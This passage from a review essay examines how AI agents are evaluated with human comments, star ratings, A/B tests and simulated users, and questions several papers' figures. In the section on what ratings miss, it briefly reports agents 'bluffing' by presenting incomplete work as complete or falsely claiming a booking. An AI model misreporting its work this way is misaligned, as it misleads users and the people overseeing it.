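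On the 34 tasks not used in this work, the success rate rose from 33% to 53%. For all 40 tasks, the final rate was 55%, but *AutoLibra* gives the starting rate as 25% in one place and 30% in another. The gain of about 20 percentage points on the unused tasks is more convincing because it shows that the new prompts helped with more than the six tasks the researchers had studied. The agent ran on GPT-4o, and the results with Claude 3.5 Sonnet were similar. In MiniHack, a more complex game, the success rate rose from 10% to 25%.

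New metrics appeared as the agent improved. At first it moved almost at random, so nobody could comment on how it ordered the parts of a longer task, and a metric for coordinating subtasks emerged only after two rounds of changes. AutoLibra keeps the old metrics when it adds new ones, as programmers keep old tests to check that a new feature hasn't broken anything.

It is less clear how much of the gain came from AutoLibra. The researchers report no comparison with people who read the same 18 comments and rewrote the prompt without any metrics. They write in the main text that they ignored the success rate while editing, but in the procedure in the appendix, they edit the prompt until the game score rises. Doing that would probably produce some gain even without AutoLibra.

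In the experiment with web tasks, the researchers used the metrics to select training data instead of to guide changes to a prompt. They scored a large set of recorded trajectories and trained a small agent further on the best tenth. After three rounds, again with 18 comments each, the agent's success rate had risen from 34.8% to 39.7%. Selecting trajectories only by whether the agent reached its goal brought no significant improvement. However, the agent had already learned from trajectories selected that way before the experiment, so it may have had little to gain from more of them.

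Much of the feedback also came from experts on agents, who know which details matter and how to describe them. Five of the researchers wrote all the comments except those on one collection of 197 trajectories, where the agents' users had commented. A traveller is more likely to write "it got stuck", which gives the grounding step much less detail. Where users leave only ratings, *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derives metrics from fewer than 100 of them, although the scores correlate only modestly with people's ratings.

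### Standards that change during grading

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) found in *Who Validates the Validators?* that people partly work out what they want as they comment or grade, whereas all these methods assume they already know. The researchers had built EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria for a language model's outputs and writes several possible checks for each criterion, either as code or as instructions for a model judge. The user marks some outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen selects the checks that agree best with these marks.

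Nine practitioners with experience building such products used it for up to 40 minutes to write checks for a program that extracts well-known names from tweets. As they graded outputs, five of them wanted to add criteria for kinds of bad output they had not expected, and also reinterpreted their existing criteria. Two participants, for example, at first rejected any output containing a name that wasn't a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most of the names be proper nouns. Another participant couldn't decide whether "Nike" was acceptable when the tweet had said "#Nike", and remarked, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

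People need criteria to grade outputs, but they discover some of those criteria by grading, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. Several participants went back and changed earlier grades, while one twice marked an output as bad only to be consistent with previous decisions. In either case, the grades may mix two standards, and a check chosen to fit all the grades may match neither standard.

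Having people choose the criteria can still help. In a separate test on product descriptions, the researchers chose EvalGen's criteria themselves and compared it with an automatic predecessor. EvalGen's four checks caught 73% of the bad descriptions, while the nine automatic ones caught 49%, and both sets wrongly rejected 39% of the good ones. On a medical task, the two did equally well, though EvalGen needed three checks instead of five.

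Shankar and colleagues doubt that people's criteria would stop changing if they graded for longer, because the participants adapted their criteria to the outputs in front of them, and a new model or prompt produces different outputs. They compare the participants to teachers who revise a marking scheme as they discover common mistakes. But 40 minutes with an unfamiliar task is too short to tell, and all nine participants were developers. Travellers judging their own bookings might have firmer views from the start.

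Experts in other fields also revise their criteria. In *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), domain experts saw a chatbot's answers next to a model judge's scores. Where they disagreed with the judge, they clarified the wording of a criterion, adjusted its scale or added context. Some of these changes may have been better explanations of the same standard rather than drift. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) studied changes over a longer period, collecting human ratings of research ideas in two waves and using a set of control ideas to estimate how far the raters' standards had shifted. The researchers could then check whether a system tuned to the first wave's standards had really improved by the second.

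Developers can take the same precaution by keeping old trajectories and grading them again when the criteria change. Suppose 70 of 100 runs of the booking agent pass. The team then revises both the prompt and the criteria, and 80 of 100 new runs pass. If 78 of the old runs would also pass under the new criteria, the agent has improved by two points, and the other eight come from the change in criteria. The team can't separate the two effects without regrading the old runs.

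Despite criteria drift, developers can still write tests in advance for requirements that are clear from the start, such as never charging a card twice. Criteria for a clear explanation or a sensible itinerary are better treated as a draft until people have graded some real outputs. One participant suggested making everyone look at 20 examples first. Tests written earlier can also miss things that users come to care about. In the AISD experiment, for instance, the reference use cases were part of the benchmark from the start, so a program got no credit for meeting a need that its user discovered while trying it.

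Revising a standard does not always improve it. The participants who went from "all" to "most" may have realised that their rule was too strict, or they may have become used to mediocre outputs. A team that relaxes a criterion after reading many flawed trajectories should therefore show some of the newly acceptable ones to users who haven't seen the others. AutoLibra avoids this risk by leaving the definitions of existing metrics unchanged between rounds, which also keeps the scores comparable. However, a metric based on a mistaken early comment then stays in the set until somebody removes it.

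## How can user ratings decide between two agent designs?

Suppose the booking agent's developers are choosing between two fixes for the disabled "Pay" button. In one version, the agent summarises the fare conditions in the chat and asks the traveller to agree. In the other, it stops and sends the traveller to the airline's page to read them. Written comments can show what travellers dislike about each version, but they are a poor way to find out which one they prefer overall.

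An A/B test is better suited to this, provided that it assigns each user or conversation to a version at random. Both versions should then get the same proportion of difficult bookings and impatient travellers, apart from random differences that shrink as the test grows.

### Stars after each piece of work

Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2025) developed a method for such tests called PULSE (Prediction-powered User Label Synthesis and Evaluation) in *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*. They used it on OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, with over 36,000 sessions from more than 15,000 people doing their own work on its website.

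In PULSE, the chat window prompts the user to rate the agent's performance from one to five stars each time the agent stops working on a request. A session may include several requests, and the session's score is the average of the ratings the user gave. Only about 5% of sessions received a rating, which left 1,747 rated trajectories with an average of 4.07 stars.

PULSE picks a design at random for each new conversation and keeps that design if the user returns to the conversation. The same person may therefore use both designs in different conversations, and their opinion of the second may depend on what they got used to with the first. Several ratings from one person are also not independent.

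*Selling in the Wild* (2026), a test of sales agents on 100 websites, avoided the first problem by randomising visitors instead of conversations, so a returning visitor met the same version throughout the 153 days. The main outcomes were revenue and conversion (whether a visitor becomes a customer), so nobody had to give a rating. The researchers also ran an A/A test, which compares two groups that get the same version. A difference between the groups would point to a fault in the assignment or the logs. The A/A test passed on 98 of the 100 sites.

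Each PULSE test ran for two to three weeks and collected at least 150 ratings per design. If each design has 150 ratings with a standard deviation of 1.2 stars, the 95% margin of error for the difference between two designs is 1.96 × 1.2 × √(2/150), or about 0.27 stars. An improvement of 0.2 stars would usually go undetected, and halving the margin would take four times as many ratings. Chen and colleagues therefore looked for a way to use the 95% of sessions that users did not rate.

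### Predicting the missing ratings

They trained a model to predict a session's rating from 15 features. GPT-5-mini read the user's messages and supplied nine of these: the user's mood, the type of task and seven possible faults, such as misunderstanding the request or leaving the work unfinished. The other six came from the logs and were the number of user messages and five actions in Git, which programmers use to track versions. One of these actions is the "push", which uploads committed changes to a shared copy.

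The best predictor was a random forest, which averages the results of many decision trees. Its predictions had a correlation of only 0.29 with the real ratings (1 would be a perfect linear relationship and 0 none) and were off by about one star on average. The user's mood and pushes were the most informative features, but no single feature predicted the rating well.

Chen and colleagues also gave whole trajectories to three language models to judge the user's satisfaction. These judges did somewhat worse, with correlations from 0.14 to 0.23, and at least one, Gemini 2.5 Pro, seems to have been harsher than the users. Its guesses missed the real ratings by 2.05 stars on average. Because the real ratings averaged 4.07 out of 5, guesses that were too high can account for at most 0.93 stars of that error, so most of it came from guesses that were too low. However, the same table gives Gemini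 a mean squared error of 2.52, when an average error of 2.05 requires at least 2.05², or about 4.2. At least one of these figures must be wrong, so the harshness is uncertain. Arena, which runs public comparisons of models, also reports that model judges pick their own responses 70% more often than people pick those responses.

A predictor this weak can't replace the ratings. PULSE uses it to adjust their average instead:

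estimate = mean real rating + λ × (mean prediction for unrated sessions − mean prediction for rated sessions)

The factor λ (lambda) sets how much the predictions count. Suppose the travellers who rated one version of the booking agent gave it 4.05 stars on average. The model predicts an average of 4.00 for those same sessions and 3.90 for the unrated ones. With λ = 1, the estimate is

4.05 + 1 × (3.90 − 4.00) = 3.95

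The rated sessions looked slightly better than the others, so the estimate moves down. With λ = 0.5 it would be 4.00, and with λ = 0 the predictions would have no effect.

A consistent error in the predictions does not change the estimate. If the model's predictions were a full star lower, averaging 3.00 and 2.90, the estimate would still be 3.95, because the subtraction removes an error that affects both averages equally. Averaging the predictions for the unrated sessions alone would give 2.90. The idea comes from *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023), which uses the cases with known answers to measure how far off the predictions are, then corrects the average prediction by that amount. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the predictor is biased.

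Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, worked out which λ gives the most precise estimate. For n rated and N unrated sessions, it is

λ = Cov(rating, prediction) / [(1 + n/N) × Var(prediction)]

If the predictions are unrelated to the ratings, the covariance is zero, so λ is zero and the method uses only the real ratings. For an average, the variance formula implies that predictions shrink the confidence interval to √(1 − ρ² / (1 + n/N)) of its width without them, where ρ is the correlation between predictions and ratings. PULSE calculates the estimate for each design separately and subtracts one from the other.

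### When raters differ from everyone else

All this assumes that the rated sessions are a random sample. The documentation of GLIDE, a software package for such estimates, states this condition. PULSE doesn't meet it, because users choose whether to rate.

Suppose that annoyed travellers tend to leave without giving a rating, and that the 95% who give no rating would have given 3.50 on average. If the other 5% give an average of 4.05, the true average for all sessions is about 3.53. If the unrated sessions look like the rated ones in all 15 features, the model predicts the same average for both groups, the correction is zero, and the estimate stays at 4.05. Collecting more sessions would only make this wrong estimate look more precise. The predictions help only with differences that show up in the features. For example, if unhappy travellers write angry messages before they leave, the model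 can lower its predictions for their sessions.

Missing ratings are less likely to distort a comparison between two designs than a single average. If users who don't leave ratings are half a star less satisfied than those who do, and this is true for both designs, the difference between the designs remains correct. But a design can change who responds. If sending travellers to the airline's page makes the impatient ones leave, only patient people remain to rate that version, and it may get higher ratings for this reason alone. Developers should check whether the share of rated sessions is similar for both designs. Similar shares don't prove that the same kinds of people responded, so it also helps to ask a small random sample of the users who didn't leave ratings for their opinion.

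### What the OpenHands tests found

Chen and colleagues ran four tests. Two changed the language model. The third had the agent write a task list for complex requests, show it to the user and update it as the work progressed. The fourth changed when the agent summarises the older part of a long conversation to save money. The brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

| Change | Real ratings only | With predictions |
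|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → Claude Sonnet 4 | +3.9% (−4.0 to 11.8) | +5.0% (2.0 to 8.1) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 → GPT-5 | −7.5% (−13.6 to −1.3) | −6.9% (−11.6 to −2.1) |
| No plan → visible plan | +5.3% (−0.3 to 10.9) | +3.1% (1.4 to 4.9) |
| Different memory limit | +3.2% (−4.7 to 11.0) | +5.8% (−1.6 to 13.2) |

The main text gives slightly larger effects for the models, 5.86% and 7.8%, and summarises them as 6 to 8%. If the percentages are relative to an average of about four stars, the models differ by 0.2 to 0.3 stars and the plan adds a little over 0.1. Newer models have since replaced all three, so their ranking no longer matters much.

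Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice of model affects satisfaction more than changes to the software around it. Arena's tests of 21 combinations of models and coding tools are compatible with this, since the choice of tool could change the cost considerably even when success rates were similar. The memory test is weaker support. Chen and colleagues found no significant effect and infer that developers can save money without making users less satisfied, but the interval reaches 13.2%, so the effect could be larger than that of changing the model.

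The planning result is the most relevant to human review, because a visible plan gives users a chance to notice a misunderstanding early. Users did not have to approve the plan, unlike the engineers who used HULA at Atlassian. The version without a visible plan had no task list at all, so the gain could also come from the agent working better with a list, even if nobody looked at it. Testing a third version with a hidden list would have separated these two explanations.

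The reported gain in precision is hard to believe. Chen and colleagues report that the predictions narrowed the intervals by almost 40% on average, from 5.5% in the memory test to 65% in the planning test. By the formula above, a correlation of 0.29 should narrow them by only about 4%. A 40% reduction requires a correlation of about 0.8, and a 65% reduction requires about 0.94. Chen and colleagues attribute the variation to how well the model explained the sessions in each test, but that can hardly explain so large a gap. Logistic regression, a simpler predictor with a correlation of 0.24, narrowed the intervals by about 4% on average, close to the 3% that the formula predicts.

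One possible cause is that the random forest made predictions for the sessions it was trained on. It would have partly memorised their ratings, so its errors would look smaller than they are for new sessions, and the intervals would be too narrow. The original method requires a predictor that is independent of the rated data. If ratings are too scarce to reserve some for training, developers can use the method in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023). They divide the rated cases into groups, often ten, then train the model once for each group, leaving that group out, and measure its error only on the omitted group. Chen and colleagues used a similar division to calculate the correlation of 0.29, but they don't say whether they also did so for the intervals.

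If the true reduction was about 4%, neither the newer Claude model nor the plan made a significant difference in these tests. The real ratings show the lower rating for GPT-5 even without the predictions.

### Ratings against benchmarks

Users gave GPT-5 a low rating even though it had done well on benchmarks. Chen and colleagues sorted the sessions into seven types of task and matched each type with a benchmark that tests similar work. The table shows the change from Claude Sonnet 4 to GPT-5, so a positive number favours GPT-5. Continuous integration means automatically building and testing software after each change.

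| Type of task | User ratings | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing continuous integration | +24.1% | +28.9% |
| Fixing issues in existing code | +7.5% | +1.8% |
| Testing code | +4.0% | +21.8% |
| Administrative tasks | −4.6% | −0.8% |
| Fixing vaguely described issues | −6.1% | +15.8% |
| Research | −7.8% | +14.6% |
| Writing code from scratch | −17.9% | +19.0% |

GPT-5 was ahead on six of the seven benchmarks, but users preferred Claude Sonnet 4 for four of the seven types of task. Ratings and benchmarks favoured different models for vaguely described issues, research and new programs. In all three, the quality of a result may depend largely on what the user wants but hasn't stated, which would explain why a fixed test doesn't measure it.

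The samples are too small to establish that pattern. Chen and colleagues required only 35 ratings for each comparison. The margin of error in the GPT-5 test was about 6 percentage points with 150 ratings per design, and it would be about 13 with 35 per design. Only the first and last rows of the table show a difference larger than that.

The correlation between the two columns is also in doubt. Chen and colleagues report it as −0.18 in their table and −0.11 in their text, and call it an "anti-correlation" in their abstract, but the seven pairs of figures give about +0.30. None of these values means much, and neither does the 0.66 they report for the two Claude models, because with only seven pairs, chance alone can easily produce any correlation between about −0.75 and +0.75. The better evidence of a disagreement is that the model with the higher benchmark scores received a lower average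 rating.

*Computer Agent Arena*, a platform on which people compare agents that operate a computer, also reports that results on fixed benchmarks differ substantially from users' evaluations. *PersonaCodeBench* (2026) describes a similar result from Copilot Arena, where programmers choose between two code suggestions in their own editor. The ranking differed from the one in offline tests, and delays affected whether people accepted a suggestion. A benchmark that checks only the finished code does not measure these delays. They may have hurt GPT-5 in the OpenHands test too, since it ran with a high level of reasoning, which usually takes longer.

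Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, studied later data from OpenHands and judged success by what happened to the code instead of by ratings. They trained models to predict whether a piece of an agent's work would succeed. On real work, models trained only on benchmark runs scored between 0.45 and 0.48 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5. Faults such as insufficient testing lowered the success rate on benchmarks by 15 to 21 percentage points, but had weaker and less consistent effects in real use.

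### What the stars leave out

PULSE asks for a rating as soon as the agent stops, when a programmer may not have run the code yet. Wang and colleagues call ratings "subjective and noisy" because they can reflect first impressions, accidental clicks or bugs that users discover only later. Arena found that agents occasionally present incomplete work as complete, which it calls "bluffing". A traveller could therefore give five stars to an agent that falsely claims to have booked a flight. Asking for a second rating after the flight date would reveal the problem, though even fewer travellers would respond.

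Ratings are also only loosely related to whether users push the code. In the GPT-5 test, the share of sessions with a push fell along with the ratings, from 61% to 45%. But users rated the agent higher with a visible plan, and the share was 55% with the plan compared with 61% without it. Claude Sonnet 4 was also rated higher than an older model but had a slightly lower share, 48% compared with 50%. The last two differences could be due to chance, but they give no reason to treat a push as a substitute for a good rating. Someone who is only exploring an idea may be happy with the code and never push it.

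The number of messages is just as ambiguous. Users sent an average of 13.5 messages per session to GPT-5 and about 19 to Claude Sonnet 4. Chen and colleagues suggest that people gave up on GPT-5 earlier. They also write that users sent more messages when they saw a plan, and treat this as a sign of engagement, but their table shows the opposite, with 13.2 messages with the plan and 19.2 without it. So a similar drop in messages accompanied a lower rating for GPT-5 and a higher rating for showing the plan.

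The fault counts can also mislead, because GPT-5-mini looked for evidence of faults in the users' messages, not in the agent's actions. If a user leaves without complaining, the session shows no faults. GPT-5-mini flagged misunderstandings in 18% of GPT-5's sessions and 28% of Claude's, and unfinished work in 35% and 46%, even though users rated GPT-5 lower. Someone would have to read the trajectories before concluding that GPT-5 made fewer mistakes.

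Wang and colleagues prefer to measure "code survival", the share of lines from one piece of the agent's work that remain when the team accepts the final change. This reflects a later and more considered judgement than a star rating. However, only 4% of the pieces of work in their data have a survival measurement, about the same share as have ratings in PULSE. Code survival also gives a low score to a prototype that the user learns from and then throws away.

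Agent Arena, Arena's comparison of agents, combines five signals. It randomly assigns models to sessions and plans to do the same with other parts of the agent. Users can approve or disapprove of the result after every turn, and the last verdict on a task counts. Arena also checks whether praise outnumbers complaints and whether users accept the agent's response to a correction. It uses the logs to measure how quickly the agent recovers from a failed command and whether it tries to use tools that don't exist. The ranking at launch averaged all five signals. Developers choosing between two designs should look at the signals separately, because an average can hide that one design pleases users more while the other makes fewer errors. They still need written comments and a method such as AutoLibra to find out what to change.

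Few teams have Arena's 160,480 tasks in a week. At a response rate of 5%, collecting 150 ratings for each of two designs takes about 6,000 sessions, or two months for a booking agent with 100 sessions a day. By then the developers may have changed both versions. A/B tests with ratings suit agents that already have many users. For an early prototype, developers will usually learn more from five people who think aloud while using it. Replacing the users with language models would be faster, but in *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?* (2026), simulated tests predicted the direction of the real effect only 65 to 70% of the time.

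## Can simulated users replace people in testing?

Language models played the user in several of the experiments above, answering an agent's questions or reporting failed tests. They can also supply whole conversations for testing an agent. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used benchmark of this kind, with 115 tasks in which the agent serves a shop's customers and 50 in which it serves an airline's.

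### One customer, many runs

In one retail task, GPT-4 plays Mei Davis, a customer who is in debt, sad and very brief. Mei wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only the return or the exchange, she prefers whichever saves more money, but she wants to know how much each would save. The agent has the shop's rules and tools for reading and changing the database, but it can learn what Mei wants only from her messages.

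The two models take turns. GPT-4 receives the conversation so far, but not the agent's tool calls, and writes either Mei's next message or a stop marker that ends the conversation. The shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order. The agent should therefore explain that Mei can get $54.04 back for the bottle or save $41.64 through the exchanges, and then return the bottle. Afterwards a program compares the database with the expected final state and searches the agent's messages for the two amounts. Yao and colleagues wrote each task so that only one outcome is correct, so nobody has to grade the conversation. However, the check misses some violations of the shop's rules. For example, an agent that returns the bottle without asking Mei to confirm still passes.

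Developers can repeat a task many times, keeping the simulated user's goal the same while its wording varies. This lets them measure the agent's consistency with pass^k, the chance that it succeeds in all k attempts at a task. GPT-4o, the best agent in the 2024 test, succeeded in about 61% of retail runs, but its chance of succeeding in all eight of eight attempts was below 25%. Each conversation cost 38 cents for the agent and 23 cents for the simulated user. At those prices, running all 115 retail tasks once costs about $70, although Yao and colleagues put the figure at about $200.

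They also examined 40 failed conversations and traced four of them to mistakes or ambiguities in the customer's instructions. In another case, the simulated customer accepted a lamp without checking whether it had the features she wanted. Yao and colleagues point out that real customers are careless too, but a test is realistic only if the simulated customers are careless about as often as real ones, and in similar ways.

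### The same tasks with 451 people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues checked this in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) by running the 165 tasks with 451 people in the United States. The participants read a customer's instructions, played that customer in a chat with an agent running on GPT-5.2, and filled in a survey. Three separate groups covered all the tasks. The researchers also had 31 language models play the same customers with the same agent.

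The models were wordier and more polite than the people. GPT-4o is a typical example:

| Share of the user's messages that | People | GPT-4o as user |
|---|---|---|
| have three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| contain "please", "thanks", "sorry" or similar | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| propose a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulated users also gave more information than people did, and gave it earlier. UserLM-8b, a model trained to imitate users, averaged 4.8 details per message, such as order numbers and email addresses, compared with 2.6 for people. In a task about returning an air purifier, the agent asked for a name, a postcode and, if the customer had it, the order number. The person typed "Daiki Johnson 80273" and needed eight messages to finish. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered each point in full sentences, wrote that it didn't remember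 the order number, and finished in three messages.

Simulated users pushed back less often than people did. When the agent opened the wrong flight reservation, the person wrote "Wrong reservation" twice. GPT-4o, playing the user, apologised for its own confusion and told the agent to add three bags to a reservation that the agent had just identified as a different trip. The statistics on pushback are less certain than these examples, because the researchers counted words such as "instead" anywhere in the conversation, whether or not the agent had just made a mistake.

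The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models simulating users, reaching 77.8% with the easiest. Its success rate was below 63.6% with the four models trained specifically to imitate people, but Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute this to those models' trouble following the task instructions. A simulator that makes the agent's job harder is therefore not necessarily more realistic.

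The researchers also sorted the tasks by difficulty and compared success rates within each level. Results from different groups of people differed by 8.1 percentage points on average, and results with GPT-4o differed from those with people by 9.6. By this measure, GPT-4o was almost as good a substitute as another group of people. But its communication style was among the least human, so success rates alone are a poor guide to whether a simulator behaves like a person.

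When the researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration, its overall similarity to people dropped from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. Its share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people on those tasks, but its expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people. The test covered only 50 tasks and one set of instructions, so a better prompt may exist.

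Simulated users can also grade the agent, but their grades were too high overall. GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations as the participants, and its scores were higher by 18% of the length of the scale overall and by 55% for how human the agent seemed. Its scores for task completion were slightly lower than the participants' scores.

People also disagreed with the automatic check, and considered the task a success in 70.6% of the conversations that failed it. Zhou, Sun and colleagues conclude that the check misses much of what users care about, and it certainly ignores effort and tone. But the participants could not see the database, so some may have believed an agent that wrongly reported a completed return. *GAUGE* (2026) found that human raters' satisfaction was unrelated to whether customer service agents completed their tasks. A model judge can therefore agree with people and still rank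 the agents wrongly. A test needs both the state of the database and the user's opinion.

### Errors that depend on the customer

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, first kept the agent the same and changed only the simulated user. On the retail tasks, a GPT-4o agent succeeded in 67.0% of conversations when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A team that updated its simulator between two tests could mistake a gain like this for an improvement in its agent.

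The researchers then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about 40 in most groups. Each person completed four of 18 retail tasks. The simulation results understated the agent's success on the hardest tasks, where the agent had failed all five runs with simulated users but succeeded in 30.8% of attempts with the American participants. They overstated its success on tasks where it had succeeded in 60% of simulated runs, because it succeeded in only 39.0% of attempts with the Americans.

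Part of that pattern may come from the method, because Seshadri and colleagues used the same five simulated runs of each task both to sort the tasks by difficulty and to compare with the results from people. An agent whose true success rate on a task is 20% will fail five times in a row about a third of the time (0.8^5), so some of the "impossible" tasks might have gone better in a second round with the same simulator. When the researchers repeated the simulation with a less polite customer, 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different level of difficulty.

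The differences between groups of people are harder to dismiss because the researchers compared every group with the same simulated results. The last column gives the average gap between success with people and with simulated users, so a lower number means a better match. All participants in the table were between 18 and 34.

| Participants | Agent's success | Gap to simulation |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 points |
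| US, African American Vernacular English | 41.0% | 18.9 points |
| India | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

The difference in success between speakers of the two American dialects was statistically significant when the researchers included all ages, but the differences between countries were not. The dialect gap was largest among people over 55, at 52.1% and 33.4%, though the second figure comes from only 22 people. All the speakers of the standard dialect were White and all the speakers of the other were Black, so the study can't separate dialect from other differences between the groups. Whatever the cause, a simulated test can look acceptable to a developer while the agent serves some customers much worse than others.

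Conversations with simulated users also failed for different reasons than those with people. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failures of each kind and blamed the agent for 49% of the simulated ones and about a quarter of those with people. They blamed the user for 40% of the simulated failures and 62% of those with people. A developer who reads only simulated failures will probably work on the agent's tool calls and overlook the questions that confuse people. However, the participants were working through someone else's shopping list and might have made fewer mistakes with their own orders.

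### Customers who can say no

Both studies assigned goals to people and models, so Mei Davis, for example, can't decide to keep the water bottle after all. Real customers can lose interest, and whether they do may be the most important part of the conversation for an agent that sells things.

Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, studied 2,790 real conversations between a sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a payment. A simulator read part of each conversation and wrote the customer's next message, which another model then classified along with the real one. The simulated messages were close to the real ones for customers who eventually paid. Among customers who did not pay, 25.1% of real messages expressed resistance, compared with 13.5% of simulated ones, and 21.9% of real messages weighed up the offer, compared with 40.1% of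 simulated ones. Real customers wrote that they were busy and then went silent, whereas simulated customers asked about the price.

Telling the simulator that it could be impatient or uninterested made it more reluctant on average, but it became reluctant when playing the wrong customers, including those who had actually paid. An agent tuned on such conversations could learn to keep pushing people who want to leave. The evidence comes from one service, and the size of the effect may differ for a shop or an airline.

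In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025) asked 40 people to shop with Rufus, Amazon's conversational assistant, for items such as a monitor or a hiking jacket. They then gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a profile of each person, drawn from a long survey, and had it repeat the tasks on the real website as that person's "digital twin".

The twins sent about as many messages per session as the people, 2.1 compared with 1.9. They also matched the people's decisions on whether to buy, with a score of 0.9 out of 1, but every participant chose something to buy, so a program that always buys would have scored 1. Twin and person picked the same product in only 1.3% of cases, or one session in 80. The shop sold many similar monitors, so chance could explain much of this mismatch, and Sun and colleagues did not test whether people would repeat their own choices. But the twins also opened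 more of the recommended products and asked more follow-up questions than the people did, and their sequences of actions had little in common with the people's.

The differences in their comments matter more for design. Some people were annoyed that Rufus showed them clothes for the wrong gender, or that they saw fewer options than in an ordinary search. The twins rarely reported frustration and praised how well Rufus organised its answers, yet they were less satisfied with the products they had chosen, at 3.97 out of 5 compared with 4.5 for people. GPT-5.1 had erred in the other direction when it rated the customer service agent, so developers can't correct simulated ratings by subtracting a fixed amount. It is unclear from the study which group preferred Rufus to ordinary search, because the paper names the twins in a heading but the people in the text below it.

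### Simulated users inside the development loop

In AppLooper, the person who commissions an application confirms the requirements and decides on its release, while simulated people do much of the work in between. Suppose the owner wants a to-do list with reminders. A planning agent invents several virtual users, each with a device, habits and a list of things to do. One is a busy office worker who has to create a task with a category and a due time, then find it in the list. The virtual user does this in a real browser. It is not allowed to read the source code and may report only problems it has encountered.

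A testing agent reproduces the latest known failure, reads the code to find the cause, runs the existing tests and tries out the interface, but it can't change the program. A simulated owner then checks whether a repair fits what the real owner has said. It has at most two rounds, must not guess preferences, and must abstain when the owner's statements don't settle the question. The last rule is a sensible precaution against invented requirements, which can arise when one model interviews another, as in *iReDev*. The virtual users have no such safeguard, since a model makes up their habits and needs.

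The system groups the findings, and the development agent, which runs on Claude Code, makes the repairs. If the office worker's due time was missing from the list, the owner sees the report and the change, and has to create a task in the new version, not just open the page, to confirm the repair. The system labels everything the virtual users and the simulated owner find as simulated evidence and stores it separately from the actions of real people. At the end, the owner tries the main tasks, then approves the version, returns it or postpones the decision.

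He and colleagues describe a baseline in which Claude Code works with an automatic evaluator until a version passes or the run reaches 50 steps. But they report no results, so nobody can tell yet whether the virtual users find problems that the owner would have missed.

They do cite a striking figure in favour of keeping people involved: among visible cases that were eventually resolved, 91.49% required explicit correction by the user. It comes from Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, who analysed 20,574 real sessions with coding agents. GPT-5.4 searched the logs for episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done, and found 16,118. In more than 90% of these, the log does not show whether anyone solved the problem. The figure describes the other 1,504:

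| How the problem was solved | Share of 1,504 episodes |
|---|---|
| The agent fixed it after the developer objected | 91.49% |
| The developer took over | 5.52% |
| The agent corrected itself | 2.99% |

An episode entered the data only if a developer had complained, so errors that an agent noticed and repaired before anyone objected were not counted. This almost guarantees a high share of corrections by users, so we can infer little from the 91.49% about how many errors agents could fix alone. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that they saw only problems that led to visible pushback. Their result does suggest that agents can often repair an error once someone has pointed it out. These logs can't show whether a virtual user could point it out instead, which is the question AppLooper raises.

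### Where a simulated user is good enough

A developer often needs to know only whether a new version is better than the old one. Errors in the simulation distort that comparison only if they affect the two versions differently. Suppose one version of the booking agent asks for missing travel dates and another guesses them. If the simulated traveller gives the dates in the first message, both versions will do equally well, and the developer will not learn that the second books the wrong flights for people who omit the dates.

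Simulated users are safer to use in regression tests, which check that a change has not broken something that used to work. A fault that appears in a fifth of runs has a 0.4% chance of not appearing in 25 runs (0.8^25), and at the prices from *τ-bench* those runs cost about 15 dollars. The simulated traveller has to bring the agent into the situation where the fault occurs, and the automatic check has to recognise the fault, but the traveller does not have to be convincing as a person.

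Using several simulators makes a comparison less dependent on the habits of one model. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) trained assistants with simulated users and then tested them with people. Tests with simulators the assistants had not trained on showed the same weakness in generalising as the study with people. Simulators are also improving. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), ratings from specially trained simulators agreed better with human ratings than ratings from models that had only been given instructions.

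It is still hard to tell a good simulator from a bad one. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) introduced ten faults into simulated users, such as a changed goal or an instruction to favour one agent. Three existing methods for judging simulators detected only five or six of the faults. All three missed the favouritism, although it changed the ranking of the agents, and their combined scores were higher for simulators told to accept broken work. The researchers' own method detected all ten faults, but they developed it with these faults in mind. When they used it to compare six simulators, the one that ranked agents best was not the one that behaved most like the original users.

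Zhou, Sun and colleagues, who ran the comparison with 451 people, suggest comparing many versions with simulators and then having people complete a smaller set of tasks, both easy and hard, from every area the agent covers. If the versions rank differently with people, developers should not rely on the simulated ranking. The people testing the booking agent should include travellers who write in different dialects, reveal their wishes one at a time, and are free to leave without booking.

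## Do pipelines with human review do better than fully automated ones?

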